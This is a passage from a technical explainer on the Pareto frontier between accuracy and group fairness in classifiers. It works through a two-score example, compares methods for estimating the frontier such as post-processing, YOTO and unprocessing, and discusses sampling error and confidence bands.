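The threshold formula gives the same answer. With $\pi_0=\pi_1=\tfrac12$, the thresholds are $\tfrac12-\lambda$ in group 0 and $\tfrac12+\lambda$ in group 1. Group 0's threshold comes down to its low scorers' probability of 0.2 when $\lambda=0.3$. At that point group 1's threshold is 0.8, so its high scorers, at 0.9, are still selected. (Zeng and colleagues' summary formula for demographic parity leaves out the 2 in the denominator of the shift, although their general theorem implies it. With $\lambda=0.3$, that version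 would put the thresholds at $-0.1$ and 1.1, selecting all of group 0 and nobody in group 1.)

The 12-point drop in average accuracy comes entirely from group 0, where accuracy falls from 84% to 60%. Accuracy in group 1 stays at 88%. Of the 200 extra people selected, 160 have a negative label. If selection means a loan that the borrower will struggle to repay, these people may be worse off than before, and neither axis of the plot measures that harm.

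### What λ measures, and the shape of the curve

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the accuracy lost per unit of gap closed. Here it is 0.3, so closing the gap by ten points lowers accuracy by three points. Selecting a person exactly at group 0's threshold loses $1-2\eta$ correct decisions and narrows the gap in proportion to $1/\pi_0$. The ratio of the loss to the narrowing is $(1-2\eta)\,\pi_0$, which equals $\lambda$.

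The accuracy lost per unit of gap closed depends on group size. If group 0 made up only 20% of the population, with the same scores, this loss would fall from 0.3 to 0.12. The best unconstrained accuracy would be 87.2% and the accuracy at perfect fairness 82.4%, a loss of 4.8 points instead of 12. Accuracy within group 0 would still fall from 84% to 60%. The overall loss can therefore be small just because the group with the added errors is small.

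The curve never falls as the permitted gap widens. Every classifier with a gap of at most 10 points also has a gap of at most 20, so a looser limit keeps all the old options and adds new ones. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) uses the same argument for the increase in error caused by fairness constraints, which it calls the "price of fairness constraints". Once the permitted gap reaches that of the most accurate rule, here 40 points, loosening it further does not improve accuracy, so the curve is flat.

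Each further one-point reduction in the gap also lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. If an analyst chooses at random which of two classifiers to apply to each person, the accuracy and gap of the mixture are averages of the two originals, so the frontier between any two of its points lies on or above the straight line joining them. Menon and Williamson prove this, as do Zeng and colleagues. Menon and Williamson caution that their proof does not cover the ratio of selection rates, which the "four-fifths" guideline in American employment law uses instead of the difference.

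How strongly the frontier bends depends on how far people's probabilities of a positive label, $\eta$, are from one half. Menon and Williamson show that, when no decisions are random, the accuracy lost is the average of $|2\eta-1|$ over the whole population, with unchanged decisions counted as zero (their formula, in units of cost, gives half this). In their example, a feature is spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. If the label is certain, positive above zero and negative below, every changed decision loses the same amount of accuracy, so the sloping part of the frontier is straight. If the probability of a positive label rises smoothly with the feature, the changes that lose the least accuracy come first, so the frontier is curved.

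The two-score population has a straight frontier because everyone whose decision changes has the same probability of a positive label. Suppose instead that 75 of group 0's 300 low scorers had a middle score, with a 40% chance of a positive label. Selecting these 75 people would close the first 15 points of the gap and lower accuracy by 1.5 points. Closing the remaining 25 points would lower accuracy by another 7.5 points, the same rate as before. Closing the whole gap would therefore lower accuracy by 9 points instead of 12.

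### Why some decisions have to be random

In the two-score population, no pair of thresholds closes the gap on its own. If $\lambda$ is slightly below 0.3, the rule selects none of group 0's low scorers and the gap is 40 points. If $\lambda$ is slightly above 0.3, the rule selects all 300 and group 0's selection rate is 100%, 20 points higher than group 1's. At exactly 0.3, selecting or refusing a low scorer gives the same weighted sum, so the analyst can select any fraction of them, and selecting two thirds makes the gap zero.

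Without a lottery, a classifier has to treat everyone with the same score and group alike, and it does much worse:

| Largest permitted gap | Share of group 0's low scorers selected | Best accuracy with a lottery | Best accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | none | 86% | 86% |
| 30 points | one sixth | 83% | 68% |
| 20 points | one third | 80% | 68% |
| 10 points | one half | 77% | 62% |
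| 0 points | two thirds | 74% | 62% |

The 68% comes from selecting all of group 0 along with group 1's high scorers, and the 62% from selecting everyone.

Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proves in a broad setting that the best fair rule is still a threshold for each group, possibly with randomisation at the thresholds. If scores vary continuously, almost no one scores exactly at a threshold, so randomisation makes no difference. It matters when features are discrete, such as yes-or-no answers or ages in bands, because many people then have the same score. An employer may object to treating two people with identical records differently. Any tie-breaker unrelated to the label would give the same point on the frontier, but the employer would still have to defend it to the people it excludes.

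Allowing a lottery also resolves a disagreement about the curve's shape. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier*, argue that accuracy can drop suddenly as a classifier approaches complete fairness under equalized odds, so the frontier need not have the regular shape described above. Their classifiers divide people by a fixed boundary, without randomness, and the last column of the table has the same kind of sudden drops. Menon and Williamson show that with a finite number of feature values and randomised decisions, finding the frontier is a *linear program*, a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The best value of a linear program changes continuously as a limit is relaxed, so the curve consists of straight segments with no jumps, though the last segment may be steep. This also holds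 under equalized odds, which only adds more linear constraints. Tang and colleagues' warning therefore applies to organisations that will not randomise, which need to use the lower curve.

### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

For equal opportunity, the same derivation works with a different weight on each person. Selecting someone changes a group's true positive rate only if that person's label is positive, which happens with probability $\eta$. The weight is therefore $(2a-1)\,\eta/\pi_{1a}$, where $\pi_{1a}$ is the share of the population that is in group $a$ and has a positive label. Putting this into the bracket and solving for $\eta$ gives the rule

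$$\eta(x,a) > \frac{1}{\,2-(2a-1)\,\lambda/\pi_{1a}\,}.$$

Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues had earlier obtained group-dependent thresholds for exact equal opportunity.

The change of weight reverses the choice of repair. In the two-score population, $\pi_{11}=0.38$ and $\pi_{10}=0.24$. Group 1's threshold rises to 0.9, its high scorers' probability of a positive label, when $\lambda$ is about 0.34. Group 0's threshold falls to 0.2, its low scorers' probability, only when $\lambda=0.72$. Selecting a low scorer from group 0 raises that group's true positive rate only slightly, because four out of five of its low scorers have a negative label. Refusing a high scorer from group 1 loses more accuracy per person but lowers group 1's rate by much more. The way to equalise the true positive rates with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to refuse about 83 of group 1's 400 high scorers.

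| Requirement | Cheapest repair | Accuracy at perfect fairness | Cost of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Select 200 of group 0's 300 low scorers | 74.0% | 12.0 points |
| Equal opportunity | Refuse about 83 of group 1's 400 high scorers | 79.3% | 6.7 points |
| Equalized odds | Refuse about 60 of group 1's high scorers and select about 67 of group 0's low scorers | 77.2% | 8.8 points |

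Equalized odds needs two multipliers, one for the gap in true positive rates and one for the gap in false positive rates. Zeng and colleagues give the resulting thresholds.

The equal opportunity repair closes the gap by turning away people in group 1, nine tenths of whom have a positive label, and helps nobody in group 0. An employer who wanted to raise group 0's rate to 94.7% instead would have to select about 237 of its low scorers, which would lower accuracy by 14.2 points. Both repairs bring the gap to zero, but only the first lies on the frontier, so an analyst who reads only the curve and doesn't check the thresholds may adopt a policy that its supporters never wanted. The analyst can avoid this by stating the extra condition, for instance that no one the old rule selected may lose their place, and computing a new frontier under it.

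### When the classifier does not receive the group

The derivation also works for group-blind classifiers, but the weight on each person becomes an average over the groups they might belong to. Menon and Williamson's result, in the notation used here, is to select people with

$$\eta(x) > \frac12+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{\Pr(A{=}1\mid x)}{\pi_1}-\frac{\Pr(A{=}0\mid x)}{\pi_0}\right),$$

where $\eta(x)$ is now the probability of a positive label given the features alone. If the features say nothing about a person's group, the two fractions are both 1 and the threshold stays at one half. If they identify the group with certainty, the formula turns back into the group-aware one. In between, each person has their own threshold, which depends on how strongly their features suggest one group or the other. Proxies therefore enter the calculation through $\Pr(A{=}1\mid x)$, and the same population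 with other features can have a different frontier.

Menon and Williamson also describe when a fairness limit reduces accuracy only slightly. If the features hardly predict the group, or if the people likely to have a positive label are not the people likely to be in group 1, the most accurate rule already has a small gap, so few decisions need to change.

### Separating the data's share from the model's

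Suppose a company's model for the two-score population refuses half of group 1's high scorers. It has no demographic parity gap, and its accuracy is 70%, which is 16 points below the unconstrained best of 86%. Any classifier that uses the score and the group must lose at least 12 of those points to have no gap. The other 4 come from a poor choice of model, and the company could recover them without new data.

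Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, turn this split into a general method. They call discrimination that the data distribution makes unavoidable *aleatoric discrimination*, and measure it by the best possible frontier. *Epistemic discrimination* comes from choices made in developing the model, and they measure it by the model's distance from that frontier.

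Wang and colleagues compute the frontier by searching through tables of error rates instead of every possible classifier. With two groups and two labels, each table has eight numbers, which give the probability of each prediction for each combination of group and true label. These numbers determine the accuracy and all the fairness gaps. But many tables don't correspond to any possible classifier. For example, no classifier could produce an error-free table from the two scores above.

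To exclude such tables, Wang and colleagues use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is better than another. A classifier's prediction can contain no information about the group and label that the features lack, so a table is achievable only if someone could produce it by processing the features, perhaps with added randomness. Blackwell's theorem turns this into a list of inequalities. The list is infinite, so the algorithm adds inequalities as it needs them:

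1. It finds the most accurate table that meets the fairness limits and the inequalities collected so far.
2. It looks for the inequality that this table violates most.
3. If there is one, it adds the inequality to the list and starts again. Otherwise it stops.

Because the list is always incomplete, the result is an upper bound on the frontier, provided the estimates it starts from are accurate. Any fair classifier that someone has trained gives a lower bound. If the two bounds are close, the frontier lies in the narrow gap between them. Most of the tightening of the upper bound comes from Blackwell's conditions. After a single round, before the algorithm had applied any of them, the bound was close to 100% accuracy at every level of equalized odds.

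Wang and colleagues ran up to 20 rounds on each of four data sets: census income, COMPAS, German credit records, and a study of American high school students, where the task is to predict mathematics scores in five bands for four racial groups. They compared the upper bound with five published methods for making classifiers fairer. Two of these methods could trace a whole curve, and their curves came close to the bound when the methods started from a nearly ideal model. A survey from the year before counted almost 400 such methods, and Wang and colleagues conclude that testing new ones on these familiar data sets brings diminishing returns.

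That conclusion is sound for their question, which assumes a known population. They trained the classifiers on each entire data set and drew the test sets from the same records, so the results do not show how the methods would perform on new people. The bound also applies only to the features they used, which were few and coarse. For the census data, these were sex, age in 12 bands, weekly hours in 14 bands, education, marital status and relationship status.

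In their second experiment, they randomly deleted feature values from the census and COMPAS data and filled each gap with the feature's most common value. They deleted 10% of the values for men and white defendants, and 10%, 50% or 70% for women and Black defendants. As the share of missing values for women and Black defendants rose, both the upper bound and the curve of the fairness method they tested fell. This happened because predictions for that group became less accurate, and equalized odds does not let a classifier keep better error rates for the other group. Under their definition the whole loss is aleatoric, since no algorithm could recover it from the incomplete data, but an organisation could still avoid it by keeping better records.

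## Estimating the frontier from data

In practice, an analyst must estimate the frontier from a sample of people. The analyst usually trains classifiers, measures the accuracy and gap of each on people outside its training data, and keeps the undominated points. Each point belongs to a real classifier, so apart from sampling error the estimated curve can lie below the true frontier but not above it. Four common procedures differ in how much training they need and how close they come to the true frontier.

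### Post-processing one accurate model

The procedure that requires the least computation trains a model for accuracy alone and then sets a separate threshold on its scores for each group, a step known as *post-processing*. It uses the model's estimates in place of the true probabilities in the threshold formulas.

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train several models on the training set and keep the one that is most accurate on the validation set.
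3. Choose a list of tolerances for the gap, such as 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the model's own gap in percentage points.
4. For each tolerance, find the thresholds that give the highest validation accuracy while keeping the gap within the tolerance.
5. Apply each set of thresholds to the test set and plot the resulting accuracy and gap.

Step 4 must not use the test set. Otherwise the thresholds would fit noise in that sample, and the curve would look better than it is.

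For demographic parity, step 4 is a search for one number, the multiplier $\lambda$, which the analyst can find by repeatedly halving its range.

Equalized odds takes more work because it restricts two rates. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, solve it as a linear program. Let $u_a$ and $v_a$ be the false positive and true positive rates of group $a$. Lowering the group's threshold step by step traces out the pairs $(u_a, v_a)$ that the model can reach, known as the group's *ROC curve*. Randomising between thresholds reaches every point in the region $D_a$ that the curve encloses when straight lines fill its dents. For a tolerance $r$, the program is

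$$\min \sum_a \Big[\Pr(A{=}a,Y{=}0)\,u_a + \Pr(A{=}a,Y{=}1)\,(1-v_a)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad (u_a,v_a)\in D_a,\qquad |u_a-u_b|\le r,\qquad |v_a-v_b|\le r \quad\text{for all groups } a, b.$$

The sum is the error rate. At a tolerance of $r=0$, every group must have the same pair of rates, so a group that the model predicts well may need random decisions to match the other groups' rates. In an example that Cruz and Hardt plot, a tolerance of 0.05 removes the need for random decisions. Solving the program usually takes a few seconds.

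Post-processing works best when it can use the classifier's scores. Some versions start from yes-or-no predictions and flip a random share of them. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, prove that under a mild condition on the ROC curves, adjusting the score thresholds as well as flipping predictions gives higher accuracy at the same equalized odds gap. A curve drawn from flips alone therefore underestimates the frontier, and in their experiments several other methods were above it.

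### Retraining with a fairness penalty

Post-processing leaves the scores as they are. A developer can instead bring fairness into the training by minimising a penalised loss,

$$\mathcal L_\lambda(\theta) = \mathbb E\big[\ell(h_\theta(X),Y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{fair}}(h_\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ measures prediction error and $\lambda$ is the weight on unfairness. The developer trains a separate model for each value of $\lambda$ on a grid and plots them all.

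For the fairness term, developers use a smooth substitute for the gap, called a *surrogate*, such as the difference between the groups' average scores. The gap itself cannot be used because training changes the parameters in small steps, and a small step usually changes nobody's decision. The gap then stays the same, so it can't be used to tell which way to move the parameters.

The main advantage of this method is that the penalty needs the protected attribute only during training, so a lender that must be group-blind can still use it. The main drawback is computing time, since each model gives only one point on the frontier.

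### Constrained training by reductions

Agarwal and colleagues proposed the *reductions* approach in 2018. The developer sets a limit on the gap, and the algorithm turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary classification problems. It trains a standard classifier, checks the gap, changes the weights or labels of the training examples to correct any violation, and trains again. For example, if the current classifier selects too few people from one group, the next round increases the penalty for rejecting people from that group.

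The method works with any learner that accepts weighted examples, and the developer sets a tolerance directly instead of guessing which $\lambda$ will produce it. Little, Weylandt and Allen (2022), in *To the Fairness Frontier and Beyond*, point out that the method handles one class of models at a time, so the choice of learner limits the whole curve. Cruz and Hardt found that two versions took ten to a hundred times as long to fit as the model they were built on.

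### One network for every penalty weight

Taufiq and colleagues avoid the grid by training a single neural network that takes $\lambda$ as an extra input. They adapted the technique, You Only Train Once (YOTO), from earlier work on networks with adjustable losses. The network minimises the penalised loss averaged over many values of $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{\lambda\sim P}\Big[\mathbb E\big[\ell(h_\theta(X,\lambda),Y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{fair}}\big(h_\theta(\cdot,\lambda)\big)\Big].$$

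1. Choose a distribution $P$ that covers the penalty weights of interest.
2. During training, draw values of $\lambda$ from $P$ and feed them to the network along with the features. Special layers use $\lambda$ to rescale and shift the network's internal signals.
3. Compute the penalised loss with the same $\lambda$ and update the parameters.
4. After training, run the finished network on held-out data with many values of $\lambda$. Each value gives one accuracy and one gap.
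5. Discard the dominated points.

Taufiq and colleagues compared this with other methods on census income (Adult), COMPAS, celebrity photographs (CelebA) and online comments (Jigsaw). They also built a 95% confidence interval around the frontier and counted how many of each method's points fell on the wrong side of it.

| Procedure | Training time for one curve | Points clearly short of the frontier |
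|---|---|---|
| Post-processing (one published method) | about 8 hours | 35% |
| Penalty grid, 40 models | about 67 hours | 2% |
| Reductions, 40 models | about 60 hours | 21% |
| YOTO, one model | under 2 hours | 0% |

The YOTO network does save time, but the zero in the last row is weak evidence for it, because Taufiq and colleagues built the intervals from that same network. The 2% for separately trained models is better evidence, since it means 40 separate networks and the single one traced similar curves. The post-processing method in the table is slow because, unlike the linear program above, it has to solve a new optimisation problem for every tolerance, which takes about ten minutes each time.

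A guarantee that one network can replace many holds only if the network is large enough. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi report that the network in the original YOTO work had to be about twice as wide as the ones it replaced. In their own tests on four data sets, YOTO produced the worst curves of the five methods. An analyst who uses YOTO should train separate models at a few values of $\lambda$ and check that they do not outperform it.

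### Whether the extra effort pays

Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods as improvements on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors have distorted the comparisons. First, many of the newer methods only roughly equalise error rates, while researchers usually apply post-processing with zero tolerance, which lowers accuracy more. Second, the methods start from different underlying models, so one method may have a better curve only because its model produces better scores.

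Suppose a new method reaches 81% accuracy with a gap of 6 points, and post-processing a logistic regression (a simple weighted sum of the features) reaches 78% with no gap. If post-processing were allowed the same 6-point gap, it might reach 80%. The remaining 1-point difference in accuracy could come from the new method's way of achieving fairness or from a stronger underlying model.

To find out, Cruz and Hardt use *unprocessing*. They keep the scores of the model trained by the new method, drop the fairness limit, and choose the group-specific thresholds that give the highest accuracy. If the new model reaches 84% and the logistic regression 83%, the new method had better scores to begin with. Post-processing those same scores to a gap of 6 points gives a comparison with the same model and tolerance.

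Cruz and Hardt applied this to 11,000 trained models. Five prediction tasks came from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and a sixth came from a survey of medical care. The census tasks were to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, change of address and employment. Cruz and Hardt ran each census task with four racial groups and again with only the two largest, for a total of 11 tasks including the medical one. The data sets ranged from 49,000 to 2.3 million people.

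For each task they trained 50 versions of each of 20 algorithms, with randomly chosen settings. Four were ordinary learners: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The other 16 combined these learners with five fairness methods. Two alter the data before training, two are versions of reductions, and one builds fairness limits into gradient boosting.

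Cruz and Hardt then unprocessed all 1,000 models for a task, picked the one with the highest validation accuracy, and post-processed it at tolerances 0.01 apart. They measured the gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive or the false positive rate. On all 11 tasks, the curve from that model matched or beat every other model, within 95% confidence intervals. The methods that alter the data did poorly, and one reached small gaps only with a steep loss of accuracy.

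The result supports a simple procedure, but that procedure includes a wide search for an accurate model, so training one ordinary model with default settings does not reproduce it. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method and had to be unprocessed before it could serve as the starting point. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may have produced better scores because they used so much more computing.

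The recipe should work on data like these because post-processing is close to optimal when the scores are close to the true probabilities, as Hardt, Price and Srebro proved in 2016. Gradient boosting on large tables probably produces such scores. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and the confidence intervals were wide on the medical survey, their smallest data set. Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in 2017 where post-processing falls short, but none of the 11 tasks was one. Two of the tasks, predicting address changes and employment, were weak tests because, with only two groups, the most accurate models already had gaps below one percentage point.

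The experiments cover only error rates, so they do not show that post-processing also performs best under demographic parity. The thresholds also require the protected attribute at decision time. An organisation that is not allowed to use it needs the frontier for group-blind classifiers, and has to retrain or estimate group membership from the other features to find it.

### Reshaping the scores before post-processing

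Sakata and Fukuchi's results suggest that training can still matter under demographic parity. They want to keep post-processing because it lets an organisation change its tolerance after training, for instance if a regulator tightens the rules. So their method first trains a network whose scores suit later adjustment.

Loosening the fairness limit, starting from perfect fairness, moves each group's threshold back towards one half and reverses some decisions. Each reversal regains, on average, the $|2\eta-1|$ correct decisions lost to the limit. The gain is larger and comes sooner if many people are close to the fairest threshold. In the two-score population of the previous section, group 0's low scorers are exactly at that threshold.

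The network therefore learns to transform the features using a loss with two parts. One pulls scores that lie between one half and the fairest threshold towards that threshold, and the other keeps the predictions accurate. The fairest threshold moves as the scores change, so training has to update both together. Ordinary post-processing then sets the thresholds for any tolerance.

Sakata and Fukuchi tested the method on two tabular datasets, Adult and COMPAS, and two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace. They averaged five runs and compared curves by *hypervolume*, the area of the plot that a method's points dominate, measured from a fixed corner where accuracy and fairness are both poor. A larger hypervolume is better. The methods EPO and FairBiNN need a new model for every point on the curve.

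| Data | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | Plain post-processing | Reshaped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| UTKFace | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Adult | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

On every data set except Adult, at least one retrained method beat plain post-processing. This may not contradict Cruz and Hardt, because the two experiments differ in the fairness measure and the kind of data. Each method here also had its own underlying scores, so the comparison could be affected by the second error that unprocessing removes. On COMPAS, the best retrained method led by 0.08, which is about as large as the spread between runs.

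Reshaping the features cannot raise the best possible frontier, because it adds no information. With perfect scores, plain post-processing would be optimal. Any gain from reshaping must therefore come from correcting the errors of a model trained on limited data, which is more likely with photographs than with large tables.

### An upper bound for one model class

All these curves approach a model-class frontier from below. A disappointing curve does not by itself show whether the training method failed, the model class is too limited, or the features hold too little information. An upper bound on the model-class frontier would help check for the first problem, and Chai and colleagues propose one for a given network architecture.

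They describe a classifier by four numbers, the true positive and true negative rates in each group. Accuracy is a weighted sum of the four, and the gaps are equally simple to compute, so a computer can quickly find the most accurate combination for each tolerance. To keep the answer realistic, they add two kinds of limit:

- Overall accuracy may not exceed what the network reaches with ordinary training.
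- Accuracy within each group may not exceed the best result of ordinary training, either on that group alone or on everyone.

On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, the resulting curve was almost flat for equalized odds but fell noticeably for demographic parity as the limit tightened. Chai and colleagues conclude that equalized odds does not inherently reduce accuracy.

The two-score population shows why that conclusion does not follow. There, the most accurate rule is right for 88% of group 1 and 84% of group 0. A true positive rate of 91.4% and a true negative rate of 77.1% in both groups would give exactly those accuracies with no equalized odds gap. The bound would therefore be 86% at perfect fairness, the same as without any limit. The true figure is 77.2%, because no classifier that uses these scores can have those rates. (For demographic parity the bound would again be 86%, against a true 74%.)

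The limits apply only to accuracy and ignore which pairs of true and false positive rates a group's ROC curve allows. When base rates differ, two shared rates can be chosen to match two group accuracies, so a solution often exists even if no classifier could achieve those rates with the available features. Chai and colleagues' program can therefore produce a flat curve even when fairness would greatly reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues' method, described earlier, needs its many extra inequalities to exclude such impossible rates.

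They also offer a training method, which gives points that a real classifier achieves. It refits only the last layer of a trained network, with a separate constant for each group. Changing only the constants would be the same as setting group-specific thresholds, but the method can also change how the layer weighs its inputs. The table compares its results with those of ordinary training and of a method that only moves thresholds, averaged over three runs. The gap is the sum of the differences in true positive and false positive rates, so it can be up to twice as large as Cruz and Hardt's measure.

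| Data | Ordinary training: accuracy, gap | Thresholds only: accuracy, gap | Refitted last layer: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.6%, 38.9 points | 63.6%, 2.2 points | 63.9%, 1.0 point |
| Adult | 85.2%, 20.7 points | 82.1%, 3.0 points | 83.5%, 3.1 points |
| CelebA | 82.7%, 26.4 points | 80.8%, 5.5 points | 81.5%, 3.0 points |

The refitted layer has higher average accuracy than thresholds on all three data sets, but the margins of error overlap. The gains are small, which fits Cruz and Hardt's finding. Both methods removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by between one and about three percentage points. On a fourth data set, with three classes of drug use instead of two, refitting cut the gap from 22.6 points to 5.0 and lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 68.8%.

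### The best-possible frontier from label probabilities

Sharma and colleagues estimate the best possible frontier across all architectures without training any fair classifier. Their method needs each person's group and the probability that their label is positive, which they call a *soft label*. It doesn't need the person's features, because the optimal thresholds depend on those features only through that probability.

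The method splits the sample in two. It uses one half to estimate the group sizes and base rates, calculates the thresholds for a given $\lambda$ from these estimates, and applies those thresholds to the other half. A soft label also gives the probability that a decision is wrong, so averaging these probabilities gives the error rate without anyone's actual label. The method calculates the gap from the same decisions. To trace the curve, it repeats this process for different values of $\lambda$, using bisection to reach the desired gap.

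Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, provided that the soft labels are correct and vary continuously. By their formula, estimating the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% probability requires about 860,000 people in the second half alone, and estimating it to within five points requires about 34,000. These are worst-case figures, and smaller samples will often be enough. The guarantee applies to values of $\lambda$ fixed in advance, and they have not yet extended it to the halving search, which chooses each value after seeing the data.

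They tested the method on three sources of soft labels:

- **Artificial data.** They drew 100 features from normal distributions, so they could calculate the true probabilities.
- **CIFAR-10H.** About 50 people labelled each of a set of small photographs, and the share who chose a class served as its probability. The classes and "groups" were categories of objects, such as animals and artefacts, because no standard fairness data set comes with soft labels.
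- **Adult.** A logistic regression trained on the ordinary labels supplied the probabilities.

Over five runs, the estimated frontier had lower error at each fairness gap than the frontiers from three established methods, including reductions, and varied least between runs. A fourth method, MIFPO, usually gave an even more optimistic curve for demographic parity. Sharma and colleagues explain that MIFPO computes a different bound, which real classifiers may not be able to reach.

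The artificial data provide the strongest support because their probabilities are known. On the Adult data, errors in the logistic regression carry over to the estimated frontier. If the model assigns a probability of 95% to people of whom only 85% have a positive label, the method counts 5 expected errors per 100 selected instead of 15, and the estimated frontier is too high. A model that is right on average but misses patterns in the features makes the frontier too low, because it moves people's probabilities towards the middle. A curve that lies above every competing method is therefore not necessarily the best-possible frontier. An analyst should first check that the probabilities match the observed share of positive labels within each group.

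For the photographs, the spread of opinion among 50 viewers measures how much people disagree about a picture, which may not equal the uncertainty that remains for a classifier using the pixels. A best-possible frontier is defined for a particular feature set, and it is unclear which feature set applies when the labels come from human viewers.

### Why an estimated curve is often too low

Curves built from trained classifiers usually fall short for one of four reasons.

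A weak base model produces poor scores, which lower the curve at every tolerance. In Cruz and Hardt's detailed plots for the income and health insurance tasks, no model based on logistic regression appeared in the region of high accuracy and small gaps. When they compared pairs of models on the income data, the model with higher unprocessed accuracy also had the better curve throughout. It therefore makes sense to improve the unconstrained model first.

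When a penalty uses a loose surrogate for the gap in selection rates, it can reach zero while the gap stays large. Suppose two people in one group both score 0.6, and two in the other score 0.9 and 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so a penalty on the difference in average scores is zero, but a threshold of 0.5 selects everyone in the first group and half of the second. The penalty can also be positive when the selection rates are equal, and it then lowers accuracy to remove a difference that affects no decision. Taufiq and colleagues tested two penalties from the same earlier paper that differ in their surrogate. The share of points that fell clearly short of the frontier was 14% with one and 33% with the other.

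Equal steps in $\lambda$ do not produce equal steps in the fairness gap. On the CelebA data, Taufiq and colleagues found that the demographic parity gap rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%, so a coarse grid of $\lambda$ values could miss this bend in the frontier. The analyst can add values of $\lambda$ wherever neighbouring points lie far apart.

Sometimes a finer grid does not help, because reaching the missing points requires choosing randomly between neighbouring models, as in the two-score population. Little and colleagues prove that randomly choosing between fitted models never lowers the curve and often raises it. For example, the bank's Model 2 has 83% accuracy and a gap of 14 points, while Model 4 has 78% accuracy and a gap of 4 points. If the bank permits a gap of at most 9 points and uses one of these models for everyone, it must choose Model 4. Using each model for a random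 half of applicants keeps the gap within 9 points and raises accuracy to 80.5%.

Little and colleagues also give a quick way to find the models worth mixing. The analyst sorts all fitted models from the smallest fairness gap to the largest, then keeps each model that is more accurate than every one before it. They caution that the random decisions that mixing produces can conflict with demands for transparency and auditing.

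## Testing whether a model falls short of the frontier

A bank's model may lie inside an estimated frontier because the bank chose a poor model, or only because of who happened to be in the test sample. To tell these apart, an analyst needs to know how much measured accuracy and fairness can vary by chance from one test sample to another.

### Sampling error on each axis

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that is valid at every sample size, as long as the test cases are independent draws from the population and the analyst fixed the classifier before seeing them. For a rate measured on $n$ people, the true rate lies within

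$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Suppose a bank tests a classifier on 2,000 people, of whom 1,800 belong to group $a$ and 200 to group $b$. The table gives 95% margins from Hoeffding's inequality and from the usual normal approximation, which is narrower but less reliable in small samples.

| Measured quantity | Number of people | Hoeffding margin | Normal margin |
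|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 85% | 2,000 | 3.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Selection rate in group $a$, 62% | 1,800 | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Selection rate in group $b$, 36% | 200 | 9.6 points | 6.7 points |
| True positive rate in group $b$, 75% | 80 | 15.2 points | 9.5 points |
| Demographic parity gap, 26 points | 1,800 and 200 | 14.0 points | 7.0 points |

The margin for the gap is more than four times the margin for accuracy, so the fairness axis is usually noisier. Most of the error in the gap comes from the smaller group. Testing 1,000 people from each group would cut the normal margin for the gap from 7.0 points to 4.2 without increasing the total number of people tested, but the bank would then have to reweight the groups to estimate overall accuracy.

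Noise also inflates small measured gaps, because a gap is an absolute difference and cannot be negative. If a classifier selects exactly half of each group in the population, the true gap is zero, but the gap measured in samples of 1,800 and 200 averages about 3 percentage points.

Comparing two models on the same people is more precise than the separate margins suggest, because only people the models disagree on affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose one model is 2 points more accurate than another on 1,000 people. If they disagree on 60 people, the normal margin for the difference is 1.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the lead. If they disagree on 200, the margin is 2.8 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

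### Choosing the best of many models

An analyst who keeps only the undominated models from a large set tends to keep those that scored well on the test data by chance. Suppose 40 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and a true gap of 10 points, and their measurement errors are independent. On the 2,000 people above, the highest measured accuracy would average about 82% and the smallest measured gap about 2 points. The estimated frontier would therefore be better than the true performance of any of the models. Real models make many of the same errors, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

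Using separate data for training, selection and final measurement avoids the optimistic bias that comes from selecting and measuring models on the same data. The analyst fits the models on the first set, chooses the undominated ones on the second, and measures only those on the third. Some of the chosen models may be dominated in the final measurement. The analyst should still report them, because dropping them would select on the final data and reintroduce the bias.

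If data are too scarce for three sets, the analyst can widen the margins to cover all the candidates at once. For 40 models, replacing $\alpha$ with $\alpha/40$ in Hoeffding's formula raises the margin for accuracy from 3.0 to 4.3 points and the margin for group $b$'s selection rate from 9.6 to 13.6 points. *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (Shi, Wang and Ma, 2026) applies a simultaneous correction for the same reason in its search of a large family of decision rules for one that beats a benchmark.

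### A confidence band around the frontier

Taufiq and colleagues build a band that allows for sampling error in the frontier itself. They start with their YOTO network, which covers all penalty weights, and a *calibration set* of people held out of training. Suppose the network at one penalty weight has 83% accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 14 points on 2,000 calibration cases, half from each group. Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of about 80% to 86% for the true accuracy and about 5 to 23 points for the true gap.

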